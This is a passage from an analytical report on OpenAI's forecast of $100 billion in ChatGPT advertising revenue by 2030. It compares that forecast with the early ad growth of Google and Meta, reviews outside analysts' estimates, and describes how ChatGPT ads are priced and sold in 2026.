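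### Revenue with fewer users or cheaper ads

The next table shows ad revenue in 2030 for three audience sizes and three levels of revenue per advertisable user, assuming 62% of weekly users can see ads. OpenAI's forecast is in the bottom right corner. The $12 in the first row is what the company expected to earn per user in 2027.

| Revenue per advertisable user | 1.5 billion weekly users | 2 billion weekly users | 2.75 billion weekly users |
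|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $11 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| $25 | $23 billion | $31 billion | $43 billion |
| $60 | $56 billion | $74 billion | $102 billion |

OpenAI would earn more from 1.5 billion weekly users at $60 than from 2.75 billion at $25. To reach $100 billion with 2 billion weekly users, it would need about $81 from each user it can show ads to, or about $108 with 1.5 billion.

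The table treats every user as equally valuable, so it probably exaggerates what OpenAI would lose by missing its user target. If OpenAI had 2 billion weekly users instead of 2.75 billion, and everyone missing was in the Asia-Pacific region or the rest of the world, ad revenue would fall by about $10 billion, to $92 billion, rather than to the table's $74 billion. This is because advertisable users there would bring in only about $22 each, at the regional amounts needed for a $60 average. Losing users in the United States would cost far more, about $2.7 billion for every 10 million advertisable users.

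Users in poorer countries may not be profitable if ads sell badly. If revenue averaged $12 per user and varied by region as Meta's does, a user in the Asia-Pacific region would bring in just under $5 a year and one in the rest of the world just under $4. The average free user cost OpenAI somewhere between $3 and $7 in computing in 2025, so ads might only cover the cost of the answers.

OpenAI may already be giving less weight to the number of users. According to Radar Digital, Bloomberg reported in early December 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told employees to prioritize a measure based on the present value of future revenue. A company using this measure would rather gain one user in the United States than ten in the Asia-Pacific region, and could reasonably decide not to pursue the last few hundred million weekly users.

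## How fast Google and Meta grew by comparison

OpenAI expects its advertising revenue to grow from $2.5 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, or about 150% a year. Google took 14 years to go from about $3 billion to more than $100 billion, and Meta took 10.

### Advertising revenue year by year

Google sold its first ads early in 2000. At the end of that year it launched AdWords, a self-serve system for buying text ads beside search results, so 2001 was the first full year of AdWords. Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), filed shortly before it listed its shares, gives ad revenue of $66.9 million for 2001 and $1.42 billion for 2003. Google's annual report *For the fiscal year ended December 31, 2005* gives the figures for 2004 and 2005. The latest figures come from the *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and from the results Meta (2026)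 published in January. Figures for the years in between come from the two companies' other annual accounts, and Google later restated a few of its figures slightly.

Meta, then called Facebook, did not publish ad revenue separately for 2007 and 2008, so the table shows its total revenue for those years. In 2009 ads made up 98% of the total.

| Year of series | Google, $ billion | Meta, $ billion | OpenAI's forecast, $ billion |
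|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 (2001) | 0.15 (2007) | 2.5 (2026) |
| 2 | 0.41 (2002) | 0.27 (2008) | 11 (2027) |
| 3 | 1.42 (2003) | 0.76 (2009) | 25 (2028) |
| 4 | 3.14 (2004) | 1.87 (2010) | 53 (2029) |
| 5 | 6.07 (2005) | 3.15 (2011) | 100 (2030) |
| 6 | 10.5 (2006) | 4.3 (2012) | |
| 7 | 16.4 (2007) | 7.0 (2013) | |
| 8 | 21.1 (2008) | 11.5 (2014) | |
| 9 | 22.9 (2009) | 17.1 (2015) | |
| 10 | 28.2 (2010) | 26.9 (2016) | |
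| 11 | 36.5 (2011) | 39.9 (2017) | |
| 12 | 43.7 (2012) | 55.0 (2018) | |
| 13 | 51.1 (2013) | 69.7 (2019) | |
| 14 | 59.6 (2014) | 84.2 (2020) | |
| 15 | 67.4 (2015) | 114.9 (2021) | |
| 16 | 79.4 (2016) | 113.6 (2022) | |
| 17 | 95.4 (2017) | 131.9 (2023) | |
| 18 | 116.3 (2018) | 160.6 (2024) | |
| 19 | 134.8 (2019) | 196.2 (2025) | |
| 20 | 146.9 (2020) | | |
| 21 | 209.5 (2021) | | |
| 22 | 224.5 (2022) | | |
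| 23 | 237.9 (2023) | | |
| 24 | 264.6 (2024) | | |
| 25 | 294.7 (2025) | | |

OpenAI's forecast for its fifth year is more than 16 times what Google earned in its fifth and almost 32 times what Facebook earned.

| | Google | Meta | OpenAI's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year above $1 billion | 2003 | 2010 | 2026 |
| First year at $2.5 billion or more | 2004 | 2011 | 2026 |
| First year at $100 billion or more | 2018 | 2021 | 2030 |
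| Years from $2.5 billion to $100 billion | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Average yearly growth over that period | 29% | 43% | 151% |

The newsletter cafetechinenglish (2026) gives slightly different figures in *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets*, where it says Google took 15 years to reach $100 billion and Meta took 14. The figure for Meta fits a start in 2007, but Google took 18 years from its first ads.

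Companies that entered the market later have not come close to OpenAI's planned speed either. Emarketer expects Amazon to reach $100 billion in 2028, which cafetechinenglish counts as 12 years after it introduced ads. Amazon already had a vast number of shoppers and records of what they bought, which suggests that an existing audience can speed up growth only so much. TikTok's owner is private and doesn't publish the app's ad revenue, but $100 billion would put OpenAI ahead of it. Netflix, which has sold ads for about four years, is much further behind.

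### Battelle's comparison

John Battelle, who wrote *The Search*, a history of Google's rise, made a similar comparison in September 2026, just after OpenAI announced that its ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) estimates that OpenAI will collect $500 million in its first full year of selling ads. He puts inflation-adjusted revenue at $169 million for AdWords' first year and $80 million for Facebook's first year after launching its News Feed. He calls OpenAI's start remarkable, but if OpenAI then grew as fast as Google did over its first five years, it would fall $67 billion short of its $100 billion forecast.

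Battelle's estimate of $500 million for 2026 looks cautious. OpenAI's annualized ad revenue passed $100 million in late March and reached $1 billion around the end of August. If monthly revenue rose by a steady percentage in between, OpenAI had earned about $175 million by the end of August. Four more months at about $83 million each would bring the total for 2026 to just over $500 million, even without further growth.

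His figure for Google seems to include money that did not come from ads. Google's total revenue in 2001 was $86.4 million, and US prices have nearly doubled since then, so that is close to $169 million today. But $19.5 million of the 2001 revenue came mainly from licensing Google's search technology to other websites. Ad revenue alone was about $131 million in today's money, so OpenAI's first year would be nearly four times as large as Google's, rather than three times.

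The Facebook comparison favors OpenAI too much. News Feed appeared in 2006, but Facebook did not launch its main advertising platform until November 2007. In 2008, the platform's first full year, Facebook's revenue was $272 million, or roughly $420 million in today's money. OpenAI's estimated first-year ad revenue is about a fifth more than that, rather than six times as much. Facebook then had around a tenth of ChatGPT's current audience.

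Battelle gets the $67 billion shortfall by multiplying $500 million by 66, which gives $33 billion in year five, and subtracting that from $100 billion. Google's total revenue actually grew 71-fold between 2001 and 2005. Most of the difference between the two multiples probably comes from an inflation adjustment, which shouldn't be made here because OpenAI's forecast is in 2030 dollars. The result also depends heavily on which part of Google's revenue one uses.

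| Measure of Google's growth, 2001 to 2005 | Growth | OpenAI in year five, starting from $500 million | Shortfall from $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Battelle | 66-fold | $33 billion | $67 billion |
| Total revenue | 71-fold | $36 billion | $64 billion |
| All advertising | 91-fold | $45 billion | $55 billion |
| Advertising on Google's own websites | 50-fold | $25 billion | $75 billion |

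The last row is the closest match to OpenAI, which, as PPC Land points out, sells ads only in its own product. From 2002 Google also placed ads on other companies' websites. By 2004 these ads brought in 49% of its ad revenue, and Google passed most of that money on to the sites. Google's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004) subtracted the payments to other sites and gave revenue of $962 million for 2003, while the later version of the filing included them and gave $1.47 billion.

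Facebook's growth makes the forecast look even more ambitious. If OpenAI started from $500 million and grew as fast as Facebook did between 2007 and 2011, it would earn about $10 billion in year five. Battelle's conclusion therefore holds in every version of the calculation, though the method is too rough to support a figure as precise as $67 billion.

### Growth from a similar size

Comparing companies by the number of years since they started favors OpenAI, because percentage growth is much easier from a small base. Google's ad revenue grew 91-fold in four years from $67 million. If OpenAI's ad revenue grew 91-fold from the $2.5 billion it forecast for 2026, it would reach $227 billion in 2030, close to a fifth of what the world now spends on advertising. A better comparison is how fast Google and Meta grew once they were already earning a few billion dollars.

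| Starting year and ad revenue | Ad revenue four years later | Growth | OpenAI in 2030 at that pace, from $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2003: $1.42 billion | $16.4 billion | 11.6-fold | $29 billion |
| Google, 2004: $3.14 billion | $21.1 billion | 6.7-fold | $17 billion |
| Meta, 2010: $1.87 billion | $11.5 billion | 6.2-fold | $15 billion |
| Meta, 2011: $3.15 billion | $17.1 billion | 5.4-fold | $14 billion |

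The first row is the fairest comparison for OpenAI. US prices have risen by roughly 80% since 2003, so $2.5 billion in 2026 is worth about as much as Google's $1.42 billion was in 2003. If OpenAI grew as fast as Google did from 2003, it would still earn less than a third of its target.

The last year of the forecast is the hardest to reconcile with this history. OpenAI expects its ad revenue to grow 89% in 2030, from $53 billion to $100 billion. Google had $51 billion in ad revenue in 2013 and grew 17% in 2014. Meta had $55 billion in 2018 and grew 27% in 2019. OpenAI's forecast increase of $47 billion is also larger than any Meta has achieved in a single year, including 2025, when its ad revenue rose by $35.5 billion.

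Facebook's revenue per user also grew more slowly than the Barclays model projects for OpenAI. Facebook earned $3.08 per monthly user in 2009, $5.11 in 2011 and $44.60 in 2023. The model projects that OpenAI will go from $3.50 per advertisable user to $60 in four years.

### What drove the earlier growth

Google and Facebook grew while businesses were moving their advertising from print and television to the internet. Companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital channels in 2001 and 6% in 2006, according to Battelle. Digital now takes more than 70% of ad spending. Google could win advertisers from newspapers without persuading them to spend more, and newspapers had no good way to match what it offered.

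Google also changed how it charged for ads. AdWords customers at first paid each time their ad appeared, but early in 2002 Google began charging them only for clicks, with a minimum of five cents each. A small firm could now try an ad for a few dollars and pay nothing if nobody clicked. In its filing, Google credits the change with helping to bring in many more advertisers, and ad revenue rose sixfold that year. More advertisers meant more bidders for each search and a better chance that one of them sold what the user wanted.

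In its 2004 filing, Google attributed the growth in 2002 and 2003 mainly to more paid clicks and more ads, rather than higher fees. It gave the same explanation for the next two years in its 2005 report. More clicks can come from more searches, more ads per search or ads that people click more often, so we can't tell from this exactly how much more Google earned per search. But growth in the Barclays model of OpenAI's ad business clearly comes mostly from higher revenue per query, with 17 times as much revenue from each query in 2030 as in 2026 and only about 2.5 times as many queries.

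Facebook grew mainly by adding users and showing them more ads. In 2011 it delivered 42% more ads than in 2010, at an average price 18% higher. It showed no ads in its mobile apps until March 2012, and its growth slowed as people moved from computers to phones. After it put ads in the mobile News Feed, ad revenue growth recovered from 36% in 2012 to 63% in 2013 and 65% in 2014. OpenAI could also find new places for ads, such as voice conversations or shopping tools, but its forecast doesn't include a separate estimate for them.

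Better targeting later let Meta charge more, but it also made the company dependent on data it did not control. Ad revenue fell 1% in 2022, partly because Apple had begun letting iPhone users block apps from tracking them. Total revenue fell from $117.9 billion to $116.6 billion, according to edgar.tools, a database of company filings.

Both companies' ad growth now comes roughly equally from higher volume and higher prices. Alphabet reported that in 2025 paid clicks on Google's search ads rose 6% and the average price per click rose 7%. Meta showed 12% more ads and charged 9% more per ad. This is impressive growth for such large businesses, but neither is close to doubling every year.

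Google could also pay for its own expansion. Its operating profit was $11 million in 2001 and $2.0 billion in 2005, whereas OpenAI has to build its ad business while losing billions of dollars a year. If investors lose patience, OpenAI may have to show more ads before it has learned to make them useful.

### The share of world advertising OpenAI would need

The accounts of Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of digital ads, allow a rough estimate of the market's size. Battelle puts their combined share at more than half of digital ad spending. They earned $491 billion from ads in 2025, but Google passed $60 billion of that to partners, such as websites that carry its ads and companies that send it searches. Estimates of market share often leave this money out. Without it, the two earned $431 billion.

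If that was half of digital ad spending, the total was about $860 billion. If digital made up 70% of all advertising, the world spent about $1.2 trillion on ads. Including Google's payments to partners would raise the estimates to about $980 billion and $1.4 trillion. The true totals could be somewhat lower, because the shares are "more than" half and "more than" 70%.

The table starts from the lower estimates and assumes that digital and total spending grow at the same rate.

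| Yearly market growth, 2025 to 2030 | World ad spending in 2030 | OpenAI's share of all advertising at $100 billion | OpenAI's share of digital | OpenAI's share of the market's growth since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.39 trillion | 7.2% | 10.0% | 52% |
| 5% | $1.53 trillion | 6.5% | 9.1% | 30% |
| 8% | $1.76 trillion | 5.7% | 7.9% | 18% |

Very few companies have ever held 6% or 7% of world advertising, though Google and Meta each have well over that today. The four largest sellers of digital advertising, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, together hold 63% of that market, and Amazon and Apple account for at most about 13 percentage points of it. OpenAI would need a share equal to most of Amazon's and Apple's combined within five years of selling its first ad.

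### Taking from rivals or enlarging the market

Battelle thinks that to grow far faster than Google did in its first five years, OpenAI would have to take a significant share from Google and Meta. In his view, advertising has finished moving from print and television to digital, and the companies that gained most from that shift have far more data, money and experience than OpenAI and will fight to protect their main source of income.

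Google and Meta would not have to shrink for OpenAI to reach its target. If the global advertising market grew 5% a year, it would add about $330 billion by 2030, more than three times OpenAI's target. But Google and Meta have usually taken most of the growth, and together they added $66 billion in 2025. In 2030, when OpenAI expects to add $47 billion, a market growing at 5% would add about $73 billion. OpenAI would need nearly two-thirds of that increase, leaving $26 billion of growth for all other sellers combined. If the market grew 8% a year, OpenAI would need a little over a third of that year's increase.

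Competition for ad spending would be more intense if OpenAI's ad revenue came mostly from search, the business most like its own. Google's search ads earned $224.5 billion in 2025, up $26.4 billion from the year before. Four more increases of that size would total about $106 billion, only slightly more than OpenAI expects to add between 2026 and 2030.

OpenAI could also compete for the money advertisers still spend outside digital channels, which is up to $360 billion a year on the same estimates. Battelle therefore goes a little too far when he calls the transition over. Much of that money buys television time, though, and a company that wants millions of people to remember its name has little use for a line of text below a chatbot's answer. Streaming services are a better fit for those advertisers.

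OpenAI could also draw revenue away from ads on ordinary websites. PPC Land reports that Google's revenue from placing ads on other companies' sites fell 3% in the last quarter of 2025 and 4% in the first quarter of 2026, partly because people who get an answer from AI have less reason to visit those sites. But Google earned $29.8 billion from this business in 2025, so replacing all of it would give OpenAI less than a third of the $100 billion it forecasts.

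OpenAI could also enlarge the market. Many businesses don't have a fixed budget for ads that lead directly to sales and keep buying them as long as they are profitable, so a profitable ChatGPT ad need not replace one on Google. A chatbot may also reach people at points where search ads rarely do. For example, someone discussing whether to repair an old boiler may decide to replace it and want a quote. But the extra spending lasts only if the ads produce extra sales. If the same customer would have found the same heating company through Google, the company has no reason to pay for both ads and will cut one of the budgets once it can measure the overlap.

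### Why OpenAI might grow faster

Inflation makes the historical comparison somewhat unfair to OpenAI. If prices rise by about 2.5% a year, $100 billion in 2030 will be worth about $70 billion in 2018 dollars. Google had passed that level by 2016 and Meta by 2020. Adjusting for inflation shortens their times by a year or two, but both still took far longer than OpenAI plans to take.

OpenAI can also copy methods that Google and Meta had to invent. Google took about two years to go from its first ads to selling AdWords only by the click, and it sold other search ads by the number of times they were shown until the end of 2003. OpenAI began its test in February 2026 and by early May offered a self-serve platform, cost-per-click pricing and software for reporting sales back to it. In 2001 many advertisers had never bought an online ad, whereas now they have staff, agencies and tracking systems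 ready to test a new seller within days. These advantages should bring in the first few billion dollars much faster than Google managed. They help less after that because, as PPC Land points out, building features quickly does not guarantee that enough advertisers will compete for each ad slot to push up prices. The same tools also let advertisers find out quickly that an ad doesn't work.

ChatGPT users often explain in detail what they want, which gives OpenAI an advantage over early Facebook, whose advertisers had to guess what users wanted. The advantage over Google is smaller, because Google has spent 25 years selling ads based on what people search for and now has a chatbot in its search service.

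OpenAI's largest advantage is its audience. ChatGPT already has about 1.2 billion weekly users, while Google and Facebook had to find most of their users and advertisers at the same time. Facebook's growth after it reached a billion monthly users in 2012 is a test of how much a large existing audience helps. It had a working ad platform by then and had just begun showing ads on phones. Its ad revenue rose from $4.3 billion that year to $26.9 billion in 2016, or about $40 billion in 2030 dollars.

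## What outside analysts forecast, January to September 2026

Outside estimates of chatbot advertising in 2030 range from $5.41 billion to more than $100 billion, partly because the lowest covers every chatbot in the United States and the highest covers OpenAI's ads worldwide. Scaled up to the whole world, the lowest estimate is perhaps $10 billion to $15 billion, still far below the $100 billion OpenAI forecast to investors.

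### Evercore and Guideline, before the first ads

A few days after OpenAI announced its ads in January, Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI told clients that ad revenue of several billion dollars in 2026, "going to $25B+ by 2030, seems reasonable". Windows Central's *Watch out, Google* reports the 2030 figure as "up to $25 billion", but Mahaney's figure was a minimum.

According to Briefly's *OpenAI could generate $25 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030*, Mahaney based his forecast on the likely size of ChatGPT's audience, what other platforms already earn from people looking to buy, and the current size of the market. His $25 billion would be around 5% of what Google and Meta earned from ads in 2025. It works out to about $15 for each of the 1.7 billion advertisable users in OpenAI's later forecast, a quarter of what OpenAI assumed per user. Zakomoldina, a reporter at the news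 site Oninvest, adds that Mahaney expected no rapid shift in market share, because Google has its Chrome browser and people are used to searching with Google.

Mahaney was writing before ChatGPT had shown an ad, and his starting point now looks too high. If OpenAI earns about $500 million from ads in 2026, its ad revenue would have to grow 50-fold to reach $25 billion in 2030. Revenue from ads on Google's own websites grew that fast between 2001 and 2005, but from a much smaller base.

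Sean Wright of Guideline, which tracks ad spending, made a lower forecast about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. MediaPost's *Benchmarking The Chatbot Ad Market* describes his model, which drew on the growth of Hulu, Meta and TikTok, the size of the paid search market, and OpenAI's own expectation that ads would supply 20% of its revenue. The model's first-year estimate was $4.9 billion, which Wright cut to $3.4 billion because OpenAI still had to build a sales operation. For 2030 he expected at least $10 billion and perhaps nearly $20 billion, though he called this more of a "futurist" scenario than an economic model.

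Wright also guessed, "completely shooting from the hip", that all chatbots together might earn $40 billion to $60 billion from ads in 2030, with OpenAI taking about 40%. That would give OpenAI $16 billion to $24 billion, which differs somewhat from his model's estimate.

### What Emarketer counts as chatbot advertising

EMARKETER published the most detailed and most sceptical outside forecast on 4 June. In its *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026* (2026), Nate Elliott expects US advertising tied to AI to grow from $32.03 billion in 2026 to $68.25 billion in 2030. Very little of that goes to chatbots. The table combines dollar figures from PPC Land (2026) and EMARKETER's *AI advertising booms as audiences and spending shift away from traditional search* with percentage shares from EMARKETER's *The AI advertising race isn't playing out as expected for marketers*. Amounts marked "about" are calculated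 from the other figures.

| Category | Where the ads appear | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-adjacent | Beside AI summaries in search results, such as Google's AI Overviews | $26.42 billion | About $39.6 billion |
| Conversational search | Inside a search engine's chatbot, such as Google AI Mode or Bing Copilot Search | About $4.7 billion | About $23.2 billion |
| Standalone chatbots | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, Amazon's Rufus | $0.96 billion | $5.41 billion |
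| Total | | $32.03 billion | $68.25 billion |

The first category is mostly ordinary Google search ads, which count as AI advertising only because an AI summary appears on the same page. Its growth therefore depends partly on how often Google shows the summaries, and much of the $68 billion is money that advertisers were already spending on search.

Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s ad strategy faces a major reality check* and Goodwin's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads could miss $100 billion revenue target* both list AI Mode among the standalone chatbots in Emarketer's $5.41 billion figure. Emarketer's definitions put it in conversational search instead. The 2026 figures support that classification, because adding conversational search to the chatbot category would bring the total to about $5.6 billion, while both articles put the chatbot total at less than $1 billion.

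The distinction matters because AI Mode is the Google product most like ChatGPT. Emarketer expects US advertisers to spend about $28.6 billion in 2030 on ads in both kinds of AI conversation combined, four-fifths of it on conversational search. So Elliott accepts that ads can work in AI conversations, but expects most of those conversations to take place on a search engine.

Emarketer has also changed its categories, so comparing its older and newer forecasts doesn't show whether it has become more or less optimistic. In June 2025 it forecast that US spending on AI search ads would rise from just over $1 billion that year to nearly $26 billion in 2029, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-driven search ad spending set to surge to $26 billion by 2029* (2025). The newer figures imply that search-adjacent ads alone earned about $10.5 billion in 2025, so the two forecasts almost certainly cover different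 things.

### Why Emarketer expects so little from chatbots

Elliott expects the price of ChatGPT's ads to fall to about $15 per thousand showings by 2030, a quarter of what OpenAI charged at launch. He compares the launch price to that of a Super Bowl commercial, which small local businesses don't buy either. He also argues that a chatbot has room for fewer ads than a page of search results, and that most people will use AI through Google.

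The forecast depends heavily on the assumed price. At $15 per thousand showings, advertisers would have to buy about 360 billion showings a year to spend $5.41 billion. If chatbots had 275 million American users, the number Mobile Dev Memo assumed for OpenAI in the United States and Canada, each user would see between three and four ads a day. Barclays assumed only four queries per user a day. Elliott says chatbots would need ads in nearly every commercial response to reach his figure. The same number of showings would bring in $9 billion at $25 per thousand, the price in April, and nearly $22 billion at the original $60.

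Elliott is probably right that the $60 price was never going to last, because prices usually fall when a seller moves from a few large sponsors to thousands of small businesses. But a $15 price leaves little room for better targeting to raise the value of each showing.

Elliott's argument about search is less clear-cut. He says search ads made money because people were already looking for something to buy, whereas a ChatGPT user may be fixing code or drafting an email. Yet he also told an Emarketer conference that most people who go to AI platforms use them for search. Both can be true, since the same person may use ChatGPT for search and for other tasks. But if search is a large part of what people do there, Google's advantage lies more in its advertisers and its audience than in what users want. He has good evidence for the advantage in audience. The number of people using Google search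 and the time they spend there each day have both risen since ChatGPT appeared, and regular AI users are more likely than average to search Google several times a day.

OpenAI's target doesn't require AI to replace search entirely or its ads to be the most effective ever created. Elliott overstates the requirements when he says the optimists' forecasts depend on both. In the Barclays version, ChatGPT handles about half as many queries in 2030 as Google did in 2025 and earns slightly less from each one.

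### Will OpenAI miss its target by 90%?

EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ad revenues may fall 90% short of OpenAI’s 2030 target* (17 July 2026) said that OpenAI's US ad revenue would fall roughly 90% short of $100 billion, which is a worldwide target. EMARKETER acknowledged that its estimate covered only the United States and, as Fast Company Middle East points out, it did not forecast OpenAI's worldwide revenue. Adweek's *OpenAI’s Ad Business Is on Pace to Miss Its Own Forecast* had put the 90% figure in its headline four days earlier.

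The 90% figure matches a calculation Elliott posted on LinkedIn in June. He wrote that OpenAI expected about $50 billion of its 2030 ad revenue to come from the United States, and that the whole US market would be a tenth of that. The $50 billion appears to be Elliott's assumption, because the leaked forecast, as Axios and The Information reported it, has no separate US figure. Comparing $5.41 billion with the full $100 billion gives a gap of 95%, even if OpenAI takes all US chatbot ad revenue.

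Emarketer's figure covers only the United States. To estimate OpenAI's worldwide ad revenue, we need to divide its US ad revenue by the share of its ad revenue that will come from the United States. The table shows the worldwide total if OpenAI takes the whole US chatbot market and if it takes 80%.

| US share of OpenAI's ad revenue in 2030 | Worldwide revenue if OpenAI takes all US chatbot ads | Shortfall from $100 billion | Worldwide revenue if it takes 80% | Shortfall from $100 billion |
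|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $7.7 billion | 92% | $6.2 billion | 94% |
| 54% | $10.0 billion | 90% | $8.0 billion | 92% |
| 45% | $12.0 billion | 88% | $9.6 billion | 90% |
| 36% | $15.0 billion | 85% | $12.0 billion | 88% |
| 25% | $21.6 billion | 78% | $17.3 billion | 83% |

For OpenAI to miss its forecast by exactly 90%, the United States would have to supply 54% of its ad revenue, or 43% if rivals took a fifth of the American market. Both shares are plausible. Meta got about 45% of its revenue from the United States and Canada in 2023. With Mobile Dev Memo's mix of users, the two countries would supply 36% of OpenAI's ad revenue if each user there brought in five times as much as a user elsewhere. The American share will probably fall, since OpenAI started selling ads in the United States and reported in August that advertisers elsewhere were bringing in a growing part of its revenue.

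The headline is roughly what Emarketer's forecast implies, although Emarketer reached it by an odd method. A shortfall of 85% to 90% would be a fair summary. OpenAI's target is more than 18 times Emarketer's number, which covers only American revenue. Converting that number to worldwide revenue would roughly double or triple it. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how much chatbot ads will earn.

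The $5.41 billion could easily be too low. It implies that US chatbot advertising will grow 5.6-fold between 2026 and 2030. Facebook's ad revenue grew 6.2-fold in four years and Google's grew 11.6-fold, both from larger starting points. If US chatbot advertising matched Google's pace, it would bring in about $11 billion in 2030. If OpenAI took all of that, and the US accounted for 45% of its ad revenue, it would earn about $25 billion worldwide. That matches Mahaney's figure and is 75% below OpenAI's target.

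EMARKETER (2026) also has a scenario in which chatbot ads, including the Gemini ads it expects Google to launch in 2027, take a significant part of the ad spending from Google's AI search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. If chatbots took a quarter of that spending in 2030, for example, US chatbot advertising would reach about $21 billion. Much of the gain would go to Google, though, and OpenAI would still be well short of $50 billion from the United States.

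### What the $1 billion run rate changed

On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. That figure is not directly comparable with Emarketer's forecast of $0.96 billion for all US chatbots, because the forecast covers calendar-year spending in one country and OpenAI was by then selling ads in more than 40.

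OpenAI's ad revenue for calendar 2026 would be about $500 million if sales stayed at August's pace, or about $1.1 billion if they kept growing as fast as they had since March. Some of that $1.1 billion would come from outside the United States, and Emarketer's total also includes Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant, so the August announcement gave Emarketer no clear reason to raise its 2026 estimate.

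The announcement cast more doubt on the January forecasts. To earn the $3.4 billion Wright forecast for 2026, OpenAI would have to average about $800 million a month from September to December, nearly ten times its August rate. The $1 billion first-year figure that MediaPost's columnist had dismissed as unsubstantiated now looks like the better guess.

Emarketer does not appear to have revised its advertising forecast since May, but it revised its forecast of AI users in October and now expects Google to overtake OpenAI in 2027, according to MediaPost's *AI Generational Shift Gives Media Buyers New Demographics* (2026). It cites Google's share of traditional search and its ability to make AI accessible to people who are less comfortable with technology. This fits Elliott's view that most people will use AI through Google.

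Other estimates since May vary widely. MediaPost reported that New Street Research's July projection of more than $100 billion came at the end of a series of scenarios for OpenAI's ads, so it may not be what the firm considers most likely. In September, Battelle estimated that OpenAI would earn $33 billion if it grew like early Google.

The table puts these estimates beside OpenAI's own. Evercore, Guideline and New Street appear to be forecasting worldwide revenue, though the published accounts do not specify the region.

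| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Area covered | 2026 | 2030 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evercore ISI | January | World, apparently | Several billion dollars | $25 billion or more | ChatGPT's large audience can earn money as search ads do |
| Guideline | About the end of January | World, apparently | $3.4 billion | $10 billion to nearly $20 billion | Growth like that of Hulu, Meta and TikTok |
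| OpenAI | April | World | $2.5 billion | $100 billion | 2.75 billion weekly users and $60 per advertisable user |
| Barclays | April | World | $2.4 billion | $102 billion | OpenAI's own figures, with four queries per user a day |
| Emarketer | May | United States, all standalone chatbots | $0.96 billion | $5.41 billion | Ad prices fall to about $15 per thousand and most AI use happens on Google |
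| New Street Research | July | World, apparently | Not reported | More than $100 billion | One of a series of scenarios |
| Battelle | September | World | $0.5 billion | $33 billion | Growth as fast as Google's in its first five years |

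## How ChatGPT ads are sold, chosen and measured, February to October 2026

OpenAI sold its first ChatGPT ads directly to a small group of large advertisers. By October 2026 it was selling ads in 89 countries, and small businesses could buy them through a website and pay only for clicks.

### From a $200,000 minimum to self-serve

When the US test began on 9 February, OpenAI charged $60 per thousand showings (CPM) and required advertisers to spend at least $200,000, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). The minimum bought about 3.3 million showings. Only companies with money set aside for experiments could pay that for an untested product.

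Prices and the minimum spend soon fell. The Keyword reported in April that the CPM had dropped to between $15 and $40, depending on the product category. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports a fall from $60 to $25 in ten weeks. OpenAI had lowered the minimum to $50,000 before abolishing it in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*.

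On 5 May OpenAI opened a test version of Ads Manager, its self-serve platform, to US businesses. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) explains that advertisers can use it to set budgets and bids, upload ads and track results. OpenAI also began letting advertisers pay per click. Large agencies such as WPP and Omnicom, and advertising technology companies such as Criteo and Adobe, can buy ads for their clients, but OpenAI's system decides where every ad appears.

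| Date in 2026 | Change in terms or tools | New places with ads |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | $60 CPM, $200,000 minimum | United States |
| April | CPM of about $25 | Australia, Canada, New Zealand |
| May | Ads Manager, CPC bidding, no minimum | |
| June | Agreement with LiveRamp on measurement | United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea |
| August | Bidding aimed at conversions | Brazil, Mexico, 31 European countries |
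| September | Test of Sponsored Agents, access for Amazon's advertisers | |
| October | Larger visual ads, further price cuts | 26 more countries, for a total of 89 |

OpenAI reported that by the end of August, most campaigns used cost-per-click (CPC) pricing or bidding aimed at outcomes such as purchases. Advertisers could also target ads by location, supply a feed of their products and use custom audiences. OpenAI did not explain how its custom audiences work. On other platforms, an advertiser typically uploads its customers' contact details, and the platform finds the matching accounts.

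MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) reports that the number of advertisers rose from 60,000 on 7 October to 100,000 two weeks later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* describes the later figure as the number that "have run campaigns" since launch, so it includes businesses that tried the ads once and stopped. OpenAI was also paying for some of the trials. Its sign-up page, *ChatGPT で広告掲載*, offered new advertisers $500 in credit if they spent $500.

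### What a click costs

At a click rate of 1%, an advertiser pays $6 per click at the launch CPM of $60 and $2.50 at a CPM of $25. If one in 50 people who click buys something, the advertising for each sale costs $300 at the launch price and $125 at the lower one, both more than most online shops could afford.

The result depends as much on the click rate as on the price:

| Share of showings that lead to a click | Cost per click at $60 CPM | At $25 CPM | At $15 CPM |
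|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $12.00 | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| 1% | $6.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| 2% | $3.00 | $1.25 | $0.75 |

OpenAI shows each advertiser its own click rate, but its May and August announcements gave no average across advertisers. Its help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. If advertisers paid those amounts, OpenAI would earn $30 to $50 per thousand impressions at a 1% click rate, or $15 to $25 at 0.5%. But advertisers usually pay less than their maximum because of how the auction works.

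With cost-per-click (CPC) pricing, the advertiser bears the risk that people click and don't buy. Bidding aimed at conversions reduces that risk because OpenAI's software looks for people who are likely to buy, but in the standard version the advertiser still pays for every valid click. In May, Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* reported that OpenAI was also planning to let advertisers bid for each action, such as a sale.

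### What the falling price shows about demand

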